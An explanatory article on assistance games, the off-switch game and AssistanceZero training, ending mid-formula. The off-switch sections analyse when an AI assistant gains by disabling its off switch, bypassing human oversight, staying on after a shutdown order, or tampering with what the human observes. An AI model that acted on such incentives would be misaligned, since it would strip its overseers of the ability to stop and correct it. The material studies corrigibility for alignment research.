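# Training neural agents to play assistance games, and what it shows about deference to humans

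## What is an assistance game, and why might an assistant accept being switched off?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine helping a person. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has to infer this from what the person does. The model fits what most people want from an assistant. It also appeals to AI safety researchers because, under certain conditions, the machine does best by letting the person switch it off.

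The idea has had several names. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues published a version called the "hidden-goal" decision problem, which treated the human as part of the machine's surroundings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a second player, who can act with the machine's learning in mind. The title's abbreviation, CIRL, was the usual name for some years. "Assistance game" has since replaced it because "cooperative" already means something else in game theory, as Freedman and Gleave explain in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022).

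An assistance game hides the goal from the machine because people are bad at writing goals down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores what the machine does, and the machine maximises the score. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up scores highest by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a different starting point, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out as three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. An assistance game is a mathematical formulation of these principles.

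### The players and what each can see

The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant, and a set of possible goals. A goal, written θ, is the information that determines the reward. For a programming task, θ might be the tests that the finished program must pass. In the block-building game that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used to train their assistant in *AssistanceZero*, θ is the plan of a house.

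The game starts in a random state with a random goal, θ, both drawn from a prior, a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state s and choose their actions, h for the human and a for the assistant. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, h, a; θ), and see what the other did. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s, h and a. Both players try to maximize the expected sum of rewards, in which a discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less.

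A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy takes in the state and θ and gives a probability for each human action. The assistant's policy takes in the history, meaning every state and action so far, and gives a probability for each assistant action. Since θ is not an input to the assistant's policy, the assistant's actions can depend on the goal only through what it has observed.

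The players have no conflict of interest. The only difficulty is that the human has information the assistant lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human therefore gains by teaching and the assistant by learning, even though the reward function has no explicit term for either.

Even simple assistance games can be hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies about the simplest form. In each round the human sees the goal θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With ten goals and five actions on each side, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies to choose from. The paper gives efficient methods by which the two players, learning separately over many rounds, approach at least a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best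 pair would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which would be a major surprise. Doing better in a large game therefore means giving up either efficiency or the guarantee.

### Fixing the human

Researchers usually simplify the game by not letting the human choose a policy freely. Instead, they assume, or learn from data, a human model P(h | s, θ), which gives the probability that a person with goal θ takes action h in state s. Once this model is fixed, the assistant can treat the person as part of the environment, with behaviour that depends on the hidden goal θ.

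With the human model fixed, the assistance game becomes a well-studied kind of one-player problem called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent acts step by step in a world whose full state it cannot see. Here the full state is the pair (s, θ), and the assistant sees only s. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the two problems are equivalent, and call the result an assistance POMDP. Its solution is the best response, the assistant policy with the highest expected reward against that human model.

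The assistant's knowledge of the goal at any moment is its belief, a probability for each θ. The belief starts at the prior and changes by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(h | s, θ)

The update raises the probability of goals that would have made the observed action likely and lowers the probability of the others. The ∝ sign means the results are rescaled to sum to one. An ideal assistant then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under its belief, including rewards from later, better-informed choices. It may be better to wait a step and watch if the human's next move will show which of two goals is right.

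An example from the CIRL paper shows how an assistance game works and where it is weak. A human and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the assistant starts out treating every θ as equally likely, and assumes that the human works as if nobody were watching and makes whichever item is worth more. If the human makes two paperclips, the assistant rules out every θ below one half, and the average of the remaining values is 0.75. The expected worth of 90 paperclips is then 67.5, while 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, so the assistant's best response is to make paperclips.

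A person whose θ is 0.52 and who works as if alone makes two paperclips, and the assistant follows with 90 more that are worth only 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own two items, but the assistant infers that θ is one half and makes the mixed batch, worth 50, so she comes out about 3 ahead. A person who understood the assistant would do this. The human model would then misdescribe her, and the assistant's policy, computed as a best response to that model, would not necessarily be the best response to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating a task as one would do it alone is not, in general, part of the best joint policy. Their own reduction of the game to a POMDP avoids this problem by choosing both players' policies together, but it assumes that the human will follow the policy chosen for her.

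A computer can work out a best response exactly in small games, but for large ones researchers usually train a policy network. This is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, which takes in what the assistant has observed and outputs a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning sets the numbers by trial and error. In each practice episode, the training program draws a goal, a simulated human acts on it according to the human model, and the network acts alongside the human without seeing the goal. The program then adjusts the numbers so that choices followed by more reward become more likely. Over very many episodes, the network may come close to a best response. A plain policy network doesn't have Bayes' rule built in, so any belief it has about the goal must form inside it during training, because forming one leads to more reward.

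Most of today's AI assistants were trained on human judgements in a different way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The human judges the answers but doesn't take part in the task. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise RLHF because raters can be fooled, so training may reward answers that merely look good, and because scoring answers one turn at a time discourages the model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the human's true goal rather than on anyone's rating of the result, and asking a question that reveals the goal can lead to a higher reward later. These advantages hold within the model, but an assistance game requires a theory of how people act on their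 goals, which RLHF does not. A shared reward also doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Scott Emmons and colleagues in which the human in such a game sees only part of the world and the assistant gains by tampering with what the human sees.

### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to keep running, even without a survival instinct, because it will not reach the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In earlier work, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's utility function (its numerical score for how good each outcome is) so that it would accept shutdown, but they could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

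Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a positive reason instead. Their game is a very small assistance game, with one decision for each player. The assistant has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. The human knows U; the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for a reward of U;
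- switch itself off, for a reward of 0;
- tell the human what it proposes and wait. The human then either allows the action, for U, or switches the assistant off, for 0.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell explained why the machine gets to choose whether the human has a say. The model was meant to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, and it can only do that if bypassing is possible.

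Suppose the human is faultless, allowing the action whenever U is zero or more and refusing it whenever U is negative. If the assistant defers, it collects U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is an expected reward of E[max(U, 0)]. (E stands for the average under the assistant's belief.) If it decides alone, it must commit itself before knowing which case it is in, and the best it can do is the larger of E[U] and 0. The value of deference, which the paper writes as Δ, is the difference:

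Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The paper's first theorem is that Δ is never negative when the human is faultless. Deferring to such a human does at least as well as acting or switching off in every case, so it cannot do worse than either on average. By the same theorem, if the assistant gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is positive and deferring is the only best move.

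With numbers: let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4.

| Assistant's move | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a faultless human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Left to itself the assistant would act, for 1.2. Deferring brings 6, so the value of deference is 4.8.

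The gain of 4.8 is the expected harm that the human prevents, 0.4 × 12, since the assistant would otherwise have acted. If the odds were even, acting would have an expected value of −1, so an assistant deciding alone would switch off and get nothing. Deferring would then gain it 0.5 × 10 = 5, the expected benefit from cases where the human lets it act. In general, Δ is the smaller of the expected harm that a refusal prevents and the expected benefit that a permission secures, which are 4.8 and 6 in the original example.

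The argument also holds with more than two possible outcomes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The booking's worth to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected worth of 10. If the assistant asks first, she agrees with probability 0.6, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does. Asking first therefore has an expected worth of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the value of deference is 18 − 10 = 8.

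The assistant in these examples defers because the human's answer gives it useful information, which requires no respect for human authority. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem in decision theory, which Neth traces to I. J. Good (1967), that free information never lowers the expected reward of someone who will use it properly. Neth finds the comparison imperfect because a person who learns something can still choose any of their original options, whereas an assistant that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway. Losing that option does no harm if the human is never wrong, because a refusal then always means that the action was bad. If the human might answer wrongly, the option can be useful, and deferring could lower the expected reward.

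### What the argument needs

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the assistant has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain how good its action is and the human's choice carries information about that. In the same example, deference loses its value if either condition is missing.

An assistant that is sure its action is worth +10 gets 10 whether it acts directly or first asks a human who never makes mistakes, so it has no reason to prefer either. Even a slight penalty for asking would lead it to act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues also find that an assistant must be uncertain about the human's utility to leave its off switch alone. They derive this uncertainty from a statistical model that learns a person's taste from a list of choices (in their illustration, how much butter the person likes in a risotto), rather than assuming it.

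However, an assistant should be only as uncertain as its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant with too much uncertainty deferred more readily but was less valuable to the human, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. Its value peaked when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Suppose the assistant is still uncertain about the action's value, U, but the human is replaced by lightning that cuts the power half the time, regardless of U. Acting at once is worth 1.2 on average, while waiting is worth half that, or 0.6. The value of deference is therefore −0.6, and the assistant does better to protect itself from the lightning. The same would be true of a human whose choices were unrelated to U. The off switch is worth preserving when the human is more likely to press it if the action is bad. Real people fall somewhere between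 the faultless human and the lightning, so the assistant's incentive to defer depends on how often they make mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a further condition, which is that the human's decision is the *only* source of information about U in their game. Suppose the assistant could learn whether the action is good some other way, say by reading the person's diary. It would then get the same 6 without asking, and if asking took any time or effort, it would prefer the diary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such an assistant might disable its off switch, find out what it wanted to know, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates this by saying that deference depends on where the assistant can get information, as well as on how well calibrated it is. That paper treats human override as a setback for an agent whatever its goal, but limits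 the claim to agents that take their goal as settled and see nothing corrective in being overruled. The assistant in the off-switch game is not such an agent as long as the human has something to tell it.

The one-page proof also depends on less obvious assumptions. Garber and colleagues point out that the two players' rewards agree exactly, asking the human carries no penalty, both players know the structure of the game, and the human knows everything the assistant knows. Freedman and Gleave add that the game lasts a single round. In their example, there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The assistant proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would comply, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose the other action. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", restores the incentive to obey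 a shutdown order, because the human can then refuse an action without also ordering a shutdown. Freedman and Gleave also observe that in such failures the assistant typically pauses or asks for more information, and seldom does what it has just been forbidden to do. Still, because such small changes break the proof, it is a weak basis for trusting a machine in settings where nothing has been proved.

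The theorem is harder to apply to machines that someone might build. It describes an ideal player that holds an explicit belief, updates it correctly and maximises expected reward, whereas a policy network has only the behaviour it learned in training. Neth remarks that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the available inference methods could not track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need, and that merely designing a system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce the risk from it. However, reinforcement learning does push a network towards whatever earns reward, and deferring earns more than acting alone in a game that meets the conditions above. This leaves open whether training a network on such a game produces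 deference.

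## What could assistance-game solvers do before 2025, and why not more?

To see whether a trained assistant defers, researchers first need to solve assistance games with more than one decision. Until 2025 they could do this only for small games. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work covered fewer than 20 possible goals, typically in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. The two main obstacles had been known for a decade. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues wrote that planning around a hidden goal takes too much computation, and that the assistant usually lacks an accurate model of the person it helps.

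### Too many histories

An assistant's best move can depend on everything the human has done so far. Suppose each player can step in one of four directions or stand still. In a three-step game, the assistant's plan needs a first move, a reply to each of the human's 5 possible first moves, and a reply to each of the 25 possible pairs of moves after that. That makes 31 decisions with five options each, so there are 5³¹ possible plans, or about 5 × 10²¹. Adding a fourth step raises the number to about 10¹⁰⁹.

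Planning with beliefs instead of full histories reduces the work, because two histories that lead to the same state and the same belief have the same best move. But the number of beliefs grows quickly with the number of goals. If every probability has to be a multiple of one tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs over two goals, 92,378 over ten, and about 20 million over twenty. In the game that Laidlaw and colleagues later built, the possible goals are 10⁴⁰⁰ house plans, so a computer could not store even one belief as a list of probabilities.

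A large number of possible plans doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since a clever method might skip nearly all of them. But Fern and colleagues proved that no efficient method works for every game, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. They fixed the human model and asked whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. This question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. It is just as hard even if the world itself contains no randomness.

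The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance game. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", and the human and the assistant take turns setting the variables. The human's hidden goal is to make one randomly chosen clause true, and the assistant earns a reward if that clause is true at the end. The human sets variables by tossing a coin. The assistant can be certain of its reward only if it can make every clause true however the coin lands, and deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

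In this proof, the human's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such games pathological. People's actions tend to reveal their goals earlier, as when someone who wants a sandwich reaches for the bread, and a solver can exploit that. The theorem therefore rules out a solver that is efficient on every assistance game, but not one that is efficient on the games people care about. Lazarski and Fisac have since identified a tractable class.

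### Someone has to play the human

A solver also has to predict what a person with each possible goal would do. Fern and colleagues expected their assistant to meet people it knew nothing about, so it started with a prior over human policies that favoured nearly optimal behaviour and updated that prior as the person acted. Later researchers mostly simulated the human with a planning program or a reinforcement-learning agent. Laidlaw and colleagues object that these simulated humans can behave quite differently from people.

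An assistant trained with the wrong model of the human can leave the person worse off than having no assistant. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who is still learning which of several options pays best. In its simulations, recurrent networks (networks with a memory of earlier steps) improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner, provided that training used the correct model of how the person learned. When the assistant was instead designed for someone who already knew the best option and made only occasional mistakes, the pair could do worse than the person alone.

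### Making the game easier

Fern and colleagues made planning manageable by restricting what the assistant could do. In their "helper action" games, the assistant offers help with one action before each of the human's moves. If the human was going to take that action anyway, the pair earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise the human ignores the offer without penalty.

A short-sighted assistant, which considers only the next move, does nearly as well here as one that knows the goal. On average, it misses no more bonuses than the entropy, in bits, of the goal distribution, a measure of the initial uncertainty. Sixteen equally likely goals have an entropy of 4 bits, so the assistant misses at most four bonuses on average. The reason is easiest to see when the goal fully determines what the human does. If the assistant predicts the most likely action and is wrong, the human's actual action had a probability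 of at most one half. Seeing it gives the assistant at least one bit of information about the goal, so it can't be wrong many times before it knows what the human wants.

The result depends on the assumption that unwanted help is harmless. That assumption also removes any need for an off switch, since a human who can ignore the assistant without losing anything has no reason to stop it. For games without this restriction, Fern and colleagues combined an explicit estimate of the goal with short-sighted rules and limited search. The resulting assistants saved people considerable effort in two simple computer games and compared favourably with a hand-coded tool for opening folders on a desktop. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that simpler, purpose-built programs could have handled all three tasks.

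The full game, in which the human also chooses how to act, is even harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a one-player problem by imagining a coordinator. At every step, the coordinator picks an action for the assistant and a rule that assigns the human an action for each possible goal. With three human actions and six goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to search over rules for the human's moves. Their planner works backwards from the end of the game, using a step called the Bellman update to compute the value of each plan from the values of its possible continuations. Before it considers the human's move, it has already fixed how the assistant would respond to each option. Because the human knows the goal, the planner can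 calculate her best move directly and discard every rule that prescribes a different one. It then searches only over the assistant's actions, and the solution is still optimal.

The method was tested on a cooking game in which the human wants one of several recipes. At every step, the human and the assistant each add one ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right dish. With two ingredients, each player has three possible actions per step.

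| Recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Time with the standard update | Time with the modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Extra ingredients caused more trouble than extra recipes. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours. An approximate version, which samples possible futures instead of computing them all, handled seven ingredients and two recipes. One of the games had about 10¹⁰ states, so the world could be fairly large as long as there were few possible goals.

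In these solutions, the human acts partly to teach the assistant what she wants. In one game she wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the assistant begins by preparing meat, which both recipes need. She then adds tomatoes if she wants soup or waits a turn if she wants a sandwich, and the assistant infers her choice from what she does. She would have no reason to wait if she were cooking alone. Pairs that played this way always made the right dish, whereas an assistant that watched a human act as if she were alone failed up to half the time.

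The modified update also allows for imperfect humans, as long as the probability of each action depends on the reward it would lead to. In a test with four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the human taught, even if she made random errors. When she behaved as if alone, success fell to about 70 per cent, and to about 40 per cent if she also made errors. Much of the success therefore depended on the human's teaching. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs that people do teach in this way, but only in a pilot study that they call very preliminary.

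### What a solved game looks like

In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues set out the advantages of assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. They compared them with systems that have two separate parts, one that works out what the human wants and another that acts on the answer. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah illustrated the difference with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes it, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling, and finishes the pie. A two-part system can't represent this plan, because separate parts handle asking and baking.

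An assistant that plans this way also has a reason to ask only about things that could change what it does. A two-part system can choose informative questions too, but it may ask about details of Alice's taste that don't affect any later decision. Shah and colleagues showed that the two-part design is a special case of an assistance game in which all communication must happen before any work, so deferring to a human in the middle of a task requires the general version.

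Laidlaw and colleagues also group a 2024 system by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with those for small games, which have around ten goals or fewer. In this system's games, the human can give instructions as well as act. The system treats an instruction as part of a plan for both players and uses Bayes' rule to infer which goal would explain both the words and the actions. Similarly, a person asked to hold "that door" can usually tell which door is meant from where the speaker is heading.

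### Training both players together

The solvers so far mostly planned with an explicit model of the human. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, instead trained two neural networks together, one as the assistant and one as a substitute for the human. Their game has just two possible goals: ten objects of two kinds lie on a five-by-five grid, and only the human player knows which kind to collect. The players move at the same time for ten steps. Both gain 1 point for each right object picked up and lose 1 for each wrong one.

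Each network learned to predict the total future reward from each possible move, and usually took the move with the highest predicted reward. Both had a memory that lasted one game, so the assistant could use what it had seen the other player do. Training ran for 150,000 updates, each on a batch of 100 games. Nobody programmed a belief, a rule for updating it, or a way of asking questions.

The trained pairs scored 4.6 on average, against 4.0 for a network playing alone and 4.9 when the assistant could see the goal. An assistant without memory collected nothing. When Woodward and colleagues subtracted 0.4 from the pair's score for every move by the human player, that player mostly stood still and the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. The assistant had learned to infer the goal from a small movement or from none.

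In other versions of the game, the assistant did something like asking questions. When the players could see only the squares next to them, the assistant followed its partner until a move revealed the goal. In another version, the assistant could see the goal in half of the games, so its partner didn't know whether the assistant needed help. An assistant that needed help moved to where its partner could see it. The partner then took a step towards the object if it was the right kind, and stayed still if it wasn't. This is evidence that reward alone can teach a network to seek information from a human player, which the argument for deference requires. It doesn't show that the network would let that player stop it.

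Woodward and colleagues then replaced the human player's network with real people. Ten participants, who saw lemons and plums instead of abstract objects, each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. Their scores averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone. The networks had scored 4.6 together. The shortfall came from the 12 per cent of games in which the assistant misread the human and collected only the wrong fruit. Excluding those games, people did as well as the networks had.

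This probably happened because each pair of networks had learned its own conventions. In one version of the game, the two players always made the same first move, but its direction varied between training runs. A person doesn't know these conventions. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many partners, so that it can't rely on one partner's conventions.

### What the 2026 theory guarantees

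The short-sighted assistant of Fern and colleagues came with a guarantee, but only for games in which unwanted help is harmless. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, which approach 63 per cent of the best possible reward, don't need that assumption, though each round of their games consists of just one human action and one reply. The authors state it in terms of regret, the gap between what the players earned and a benchmark set with hindsight:

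regret = (1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

After T rounds, the regret is at most of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code the human can use to announce a new policy, the regret falls to about the square root of T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

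The fraction 1 − 1/e comes from treating an assistant's policy as a menu, with one reply for each action the human might take. She picks the reply that best suits her goal. Each new reply adds less to a long menu than to a short one, and known methods for problems with this property reach 1 − 1/e of the optimum. To show that efficient methods can do no better, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let each reply stand for a set of goals. A reply gets a reward if its set contains the human's goal, and the human has only k signals for requesting a reply. The best menu is then the k sets that together cover the most goals, and computer scientists have known since 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e on this covering problem is NP-hard.

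The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm. For the T^(3/4) result, the assistant can use any learning method that provably adapts to a changing partner at the best possible rate. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant working with an ordinary person, or a neural network without such a proof. The bound is also loose. With five actions on each side, its main term is 25 × T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and an unstated constant. If that constant is 1, the bound exceeds the maximum possible reward until about round 400,000. The running time grows with the number of goals, so the method is infeasible for 10⁴⁰⁰ of them.

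The guarantee allows the goals to change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do, so it doesn't cover a person whose wishes shift in reaction to the assistant. If the goals can respond to the players, then in some games with five human actions, any pair of learners scores at least a third of a point less per round than the best fixed pair, where a perfect round is worth 1.

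The hardness result concerns worst-case games, so a trained network may do much better than 63 per cent on a game with helpful structure. The difficulty also comes from choosing both players' policies at once. If the human's policy is fixed, a computer can quickly find the best reply in a one-round game. A network trained against a fixed human model still has to plan over many steps, which is a separate difficulty that these theorems don't address.

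Even a network that met the guarantee might never defer. Suppose the action in the off-switch game is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −12 with probability 0.1. Always acting without asking earns 7.8 on average, which is 87 per cent of the 9 earned by letting a human who never errs decide. The figure rises to 94 per cent if all the rewards are shifted up so that none is negative, as the theorem requires.

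## How does AssistanceZero train a network to infer a hidden goal and act on it?

AssistanceZero is a method for training an assistant when there are far too many possible goals to list. Laidlaw and colleagues developed it for a game in which the assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft. One part of the assistant's neural network learns to predict which house the person wants, and a planning program uses the predictions to choose actions. The usual alternative, training a network to choose actions directly from rewards, produced assistants that barely helped.

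### The building game

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At every step, each player can do nothing, move one space in any of six directions, break a block or place one. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, partly because placing a block means choosing both a location and a type. Only a small share are valid at any moment, because players can't reach far and can't, for example, break air.

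Only the human can see the plan of the house, θ. The players cannot talk, so the assistant can learn about the house only by watching what the human does. The plans come from an earlier study, in which people were told to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down some of the larger houses to fit the grid and set some houses aside for testing. The training set contains a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so to do well on the test houses, an assistant has to learn how houses tend to look, so that it can infer much of a house from a few blocks.

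Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the plan. In one of the videos that Laidlaw and colleagues published, the human outlines the foundation and the assistant digs out the blocks inside the outline. Adding decorations requires much more specific information. The game has a version in which players must gather their own materials, but the experiments gave both players unlimited blocks. Otherwise the assistant could have helped just by fetching materials, without learning anything about the house.

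The reward measures progress towards the plan:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here s is the state before the players act and s′ is the state afterwards. The function d is the edit distance, the fewest placing and breaking actions needed to turn a given state into the finished house. A correct action shortens the distance by one and earns +1. An incorrect action, such as putting a block where the finished house has none, earns −1. Moving or doing nothing earns 0.

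A game lasts until the house is finished or 1,500 steps have passed. The discount factor is 0.95 per step, so a correct block placed 14 steps from now counts for about half as much as one placed immediately. Mistakes carry only a small penalty, because placing a wrong block loses a point but whoever breaks it earns that point back.

### Why PPO learns to build almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a training program that alternates between collecting experience and adjusting the policy. While the current policy plays, the program records its actions and rewards. It then estimates each action's advantage, A, which is how much better things went after that action than the network had predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become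 more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The adjustment raises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The "clip" function replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, once an action's probability has risen by 20 per cent, raising it further in the same round brings no gain. This keeps a few lucky results from changing the policy too much.

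A PPO network that could see the plan completed an average of 99 per cent of the house within ten minutes. But when Laidlaw and colleagues hid the plan and trained a PPO network to assist a simulated human, the assistant contributed nothing on average.

They blame the noise in the reward. If the assistant places a block that has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the average reward is +0.2, but each attempt brings either +1 or −1. It takes about 100 such attempts before an average of 0.2 is two standard errors above zero. The assistant also receives the human's rewards, which it can influence only indirectly, and each action's advantage combines rewards from many later steps.

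An untrained network places and breaks blocks more or less at random, and most of these actions are wrong. Building therefore usually loses points early in training, so the network learns to build little or nothing. It then no longer gets the experience that could teach it which blocks are right.

Laidlaw and colleagues made several changes to PPO to get the assistant to build. Removing the network's memory helped slightly. They also rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, although an assistant trained this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. Without this change, they report, the assistant either made no attempt to build or repeatedly placed and broke the same block. They also added a training signal that pushed the network to choose the right type of block whenever it placed one where the plan called for a block. With all these changes, the assistant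 built 7.2 per cent of the house, the best result among the 21 variants in their most detailed comparison. In the worst variant, the assistant's actions set the house back by 14.4 per cent.

One of these variants was also trained to predict the plan. When Laidlaw and colleagues added this task to the best version, the assistant's share fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent, even though the task might seem to teach what the assistant was missing. A network can apparently learn something about the house without using it to choose better actions.

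### One network with four outputs

AssistanceZero uses the predictions to help choose the assistant's actions. It extends AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from random play and reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero's network has two outputs for each position: a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. Before choosing a move, the program uses both outputs to guide a search through possible continuations. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual results. As the network improves, the search improves too, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

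Good guidance from the network lets the program search selectively. Silver and colleagues report that in 100 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and lost none, even though it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to compute exactly which position follows a move and who has won at the end. An assistant can't compute the next state or the reward this way, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the human's goal, θ, which is hidden from the assistant.

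Researchers had already adapted tree search to hidden information. In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), David Silver and Joel Veness used random samples both to update a belief about the hidden state and to plan from it. Their method needs a simulator of the whole problem. In *Learned Belief Search* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained a network to approximate the belief instead of computing it exactly. They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. It kept 55 to 91 per cent of the benefit of exact search while cutting computation by a factor of 35.8 to 4.6.

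AssistanceZero likewise learns its belief from examples. Its network takes in the blocks on the grid, the players' positions and who last changed each location. It also has a memory of earlier steps. Four output layers, called heads, share the rest of the network:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total discounted reward still to come.
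- The goal head gives a probability for each of the ten block types at each location in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

The goal head predicts the block type at each location separately, so it doesn't have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ plans. With 1,100 locations and ten types, it needs only 11,000 probabilities. However, if a wall is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the goal head can give each material a probability of one half at every location, but it can't represent that the blocks will match.

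This doesn't affect the expected reward of placing a single block, which depends only on the probabilities at that location. The network can still use the connection between locations when the human acts. If she places one stone block, it can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

The search needs the human-action head because the human model can predict an action only when given the goal, which is hidden from the assistant. The head learns the probability of each human action given what the assistant has seen, which amounts to averaging the human model's predictions over the assistant's belief about the goal.

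### Searching without knowing the goal

Before each action during training, AssistanceZero runs 100 simulations of how the game might continue. Together they form a tree, in which each node is a possible history and each branch is a pair of actions, one for each player. A simulation works as follows:

1. Choose an action for the assistant, using the rule below.
2. Draw an action for the human at random, with the probabilities given by the human-action head.
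3. Work out the resulting state from the rules of the game, and estimate the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
4. Repeat from the new state until the simulation reaches a history that isn't yet in the tree.
5. Run the network on this new history to get all four outputs.
6. Add the value head's estimate to the rewards collected on the way, with discounting, and use the total to update the average result of each action along the path.

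In the first step, the search picks the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

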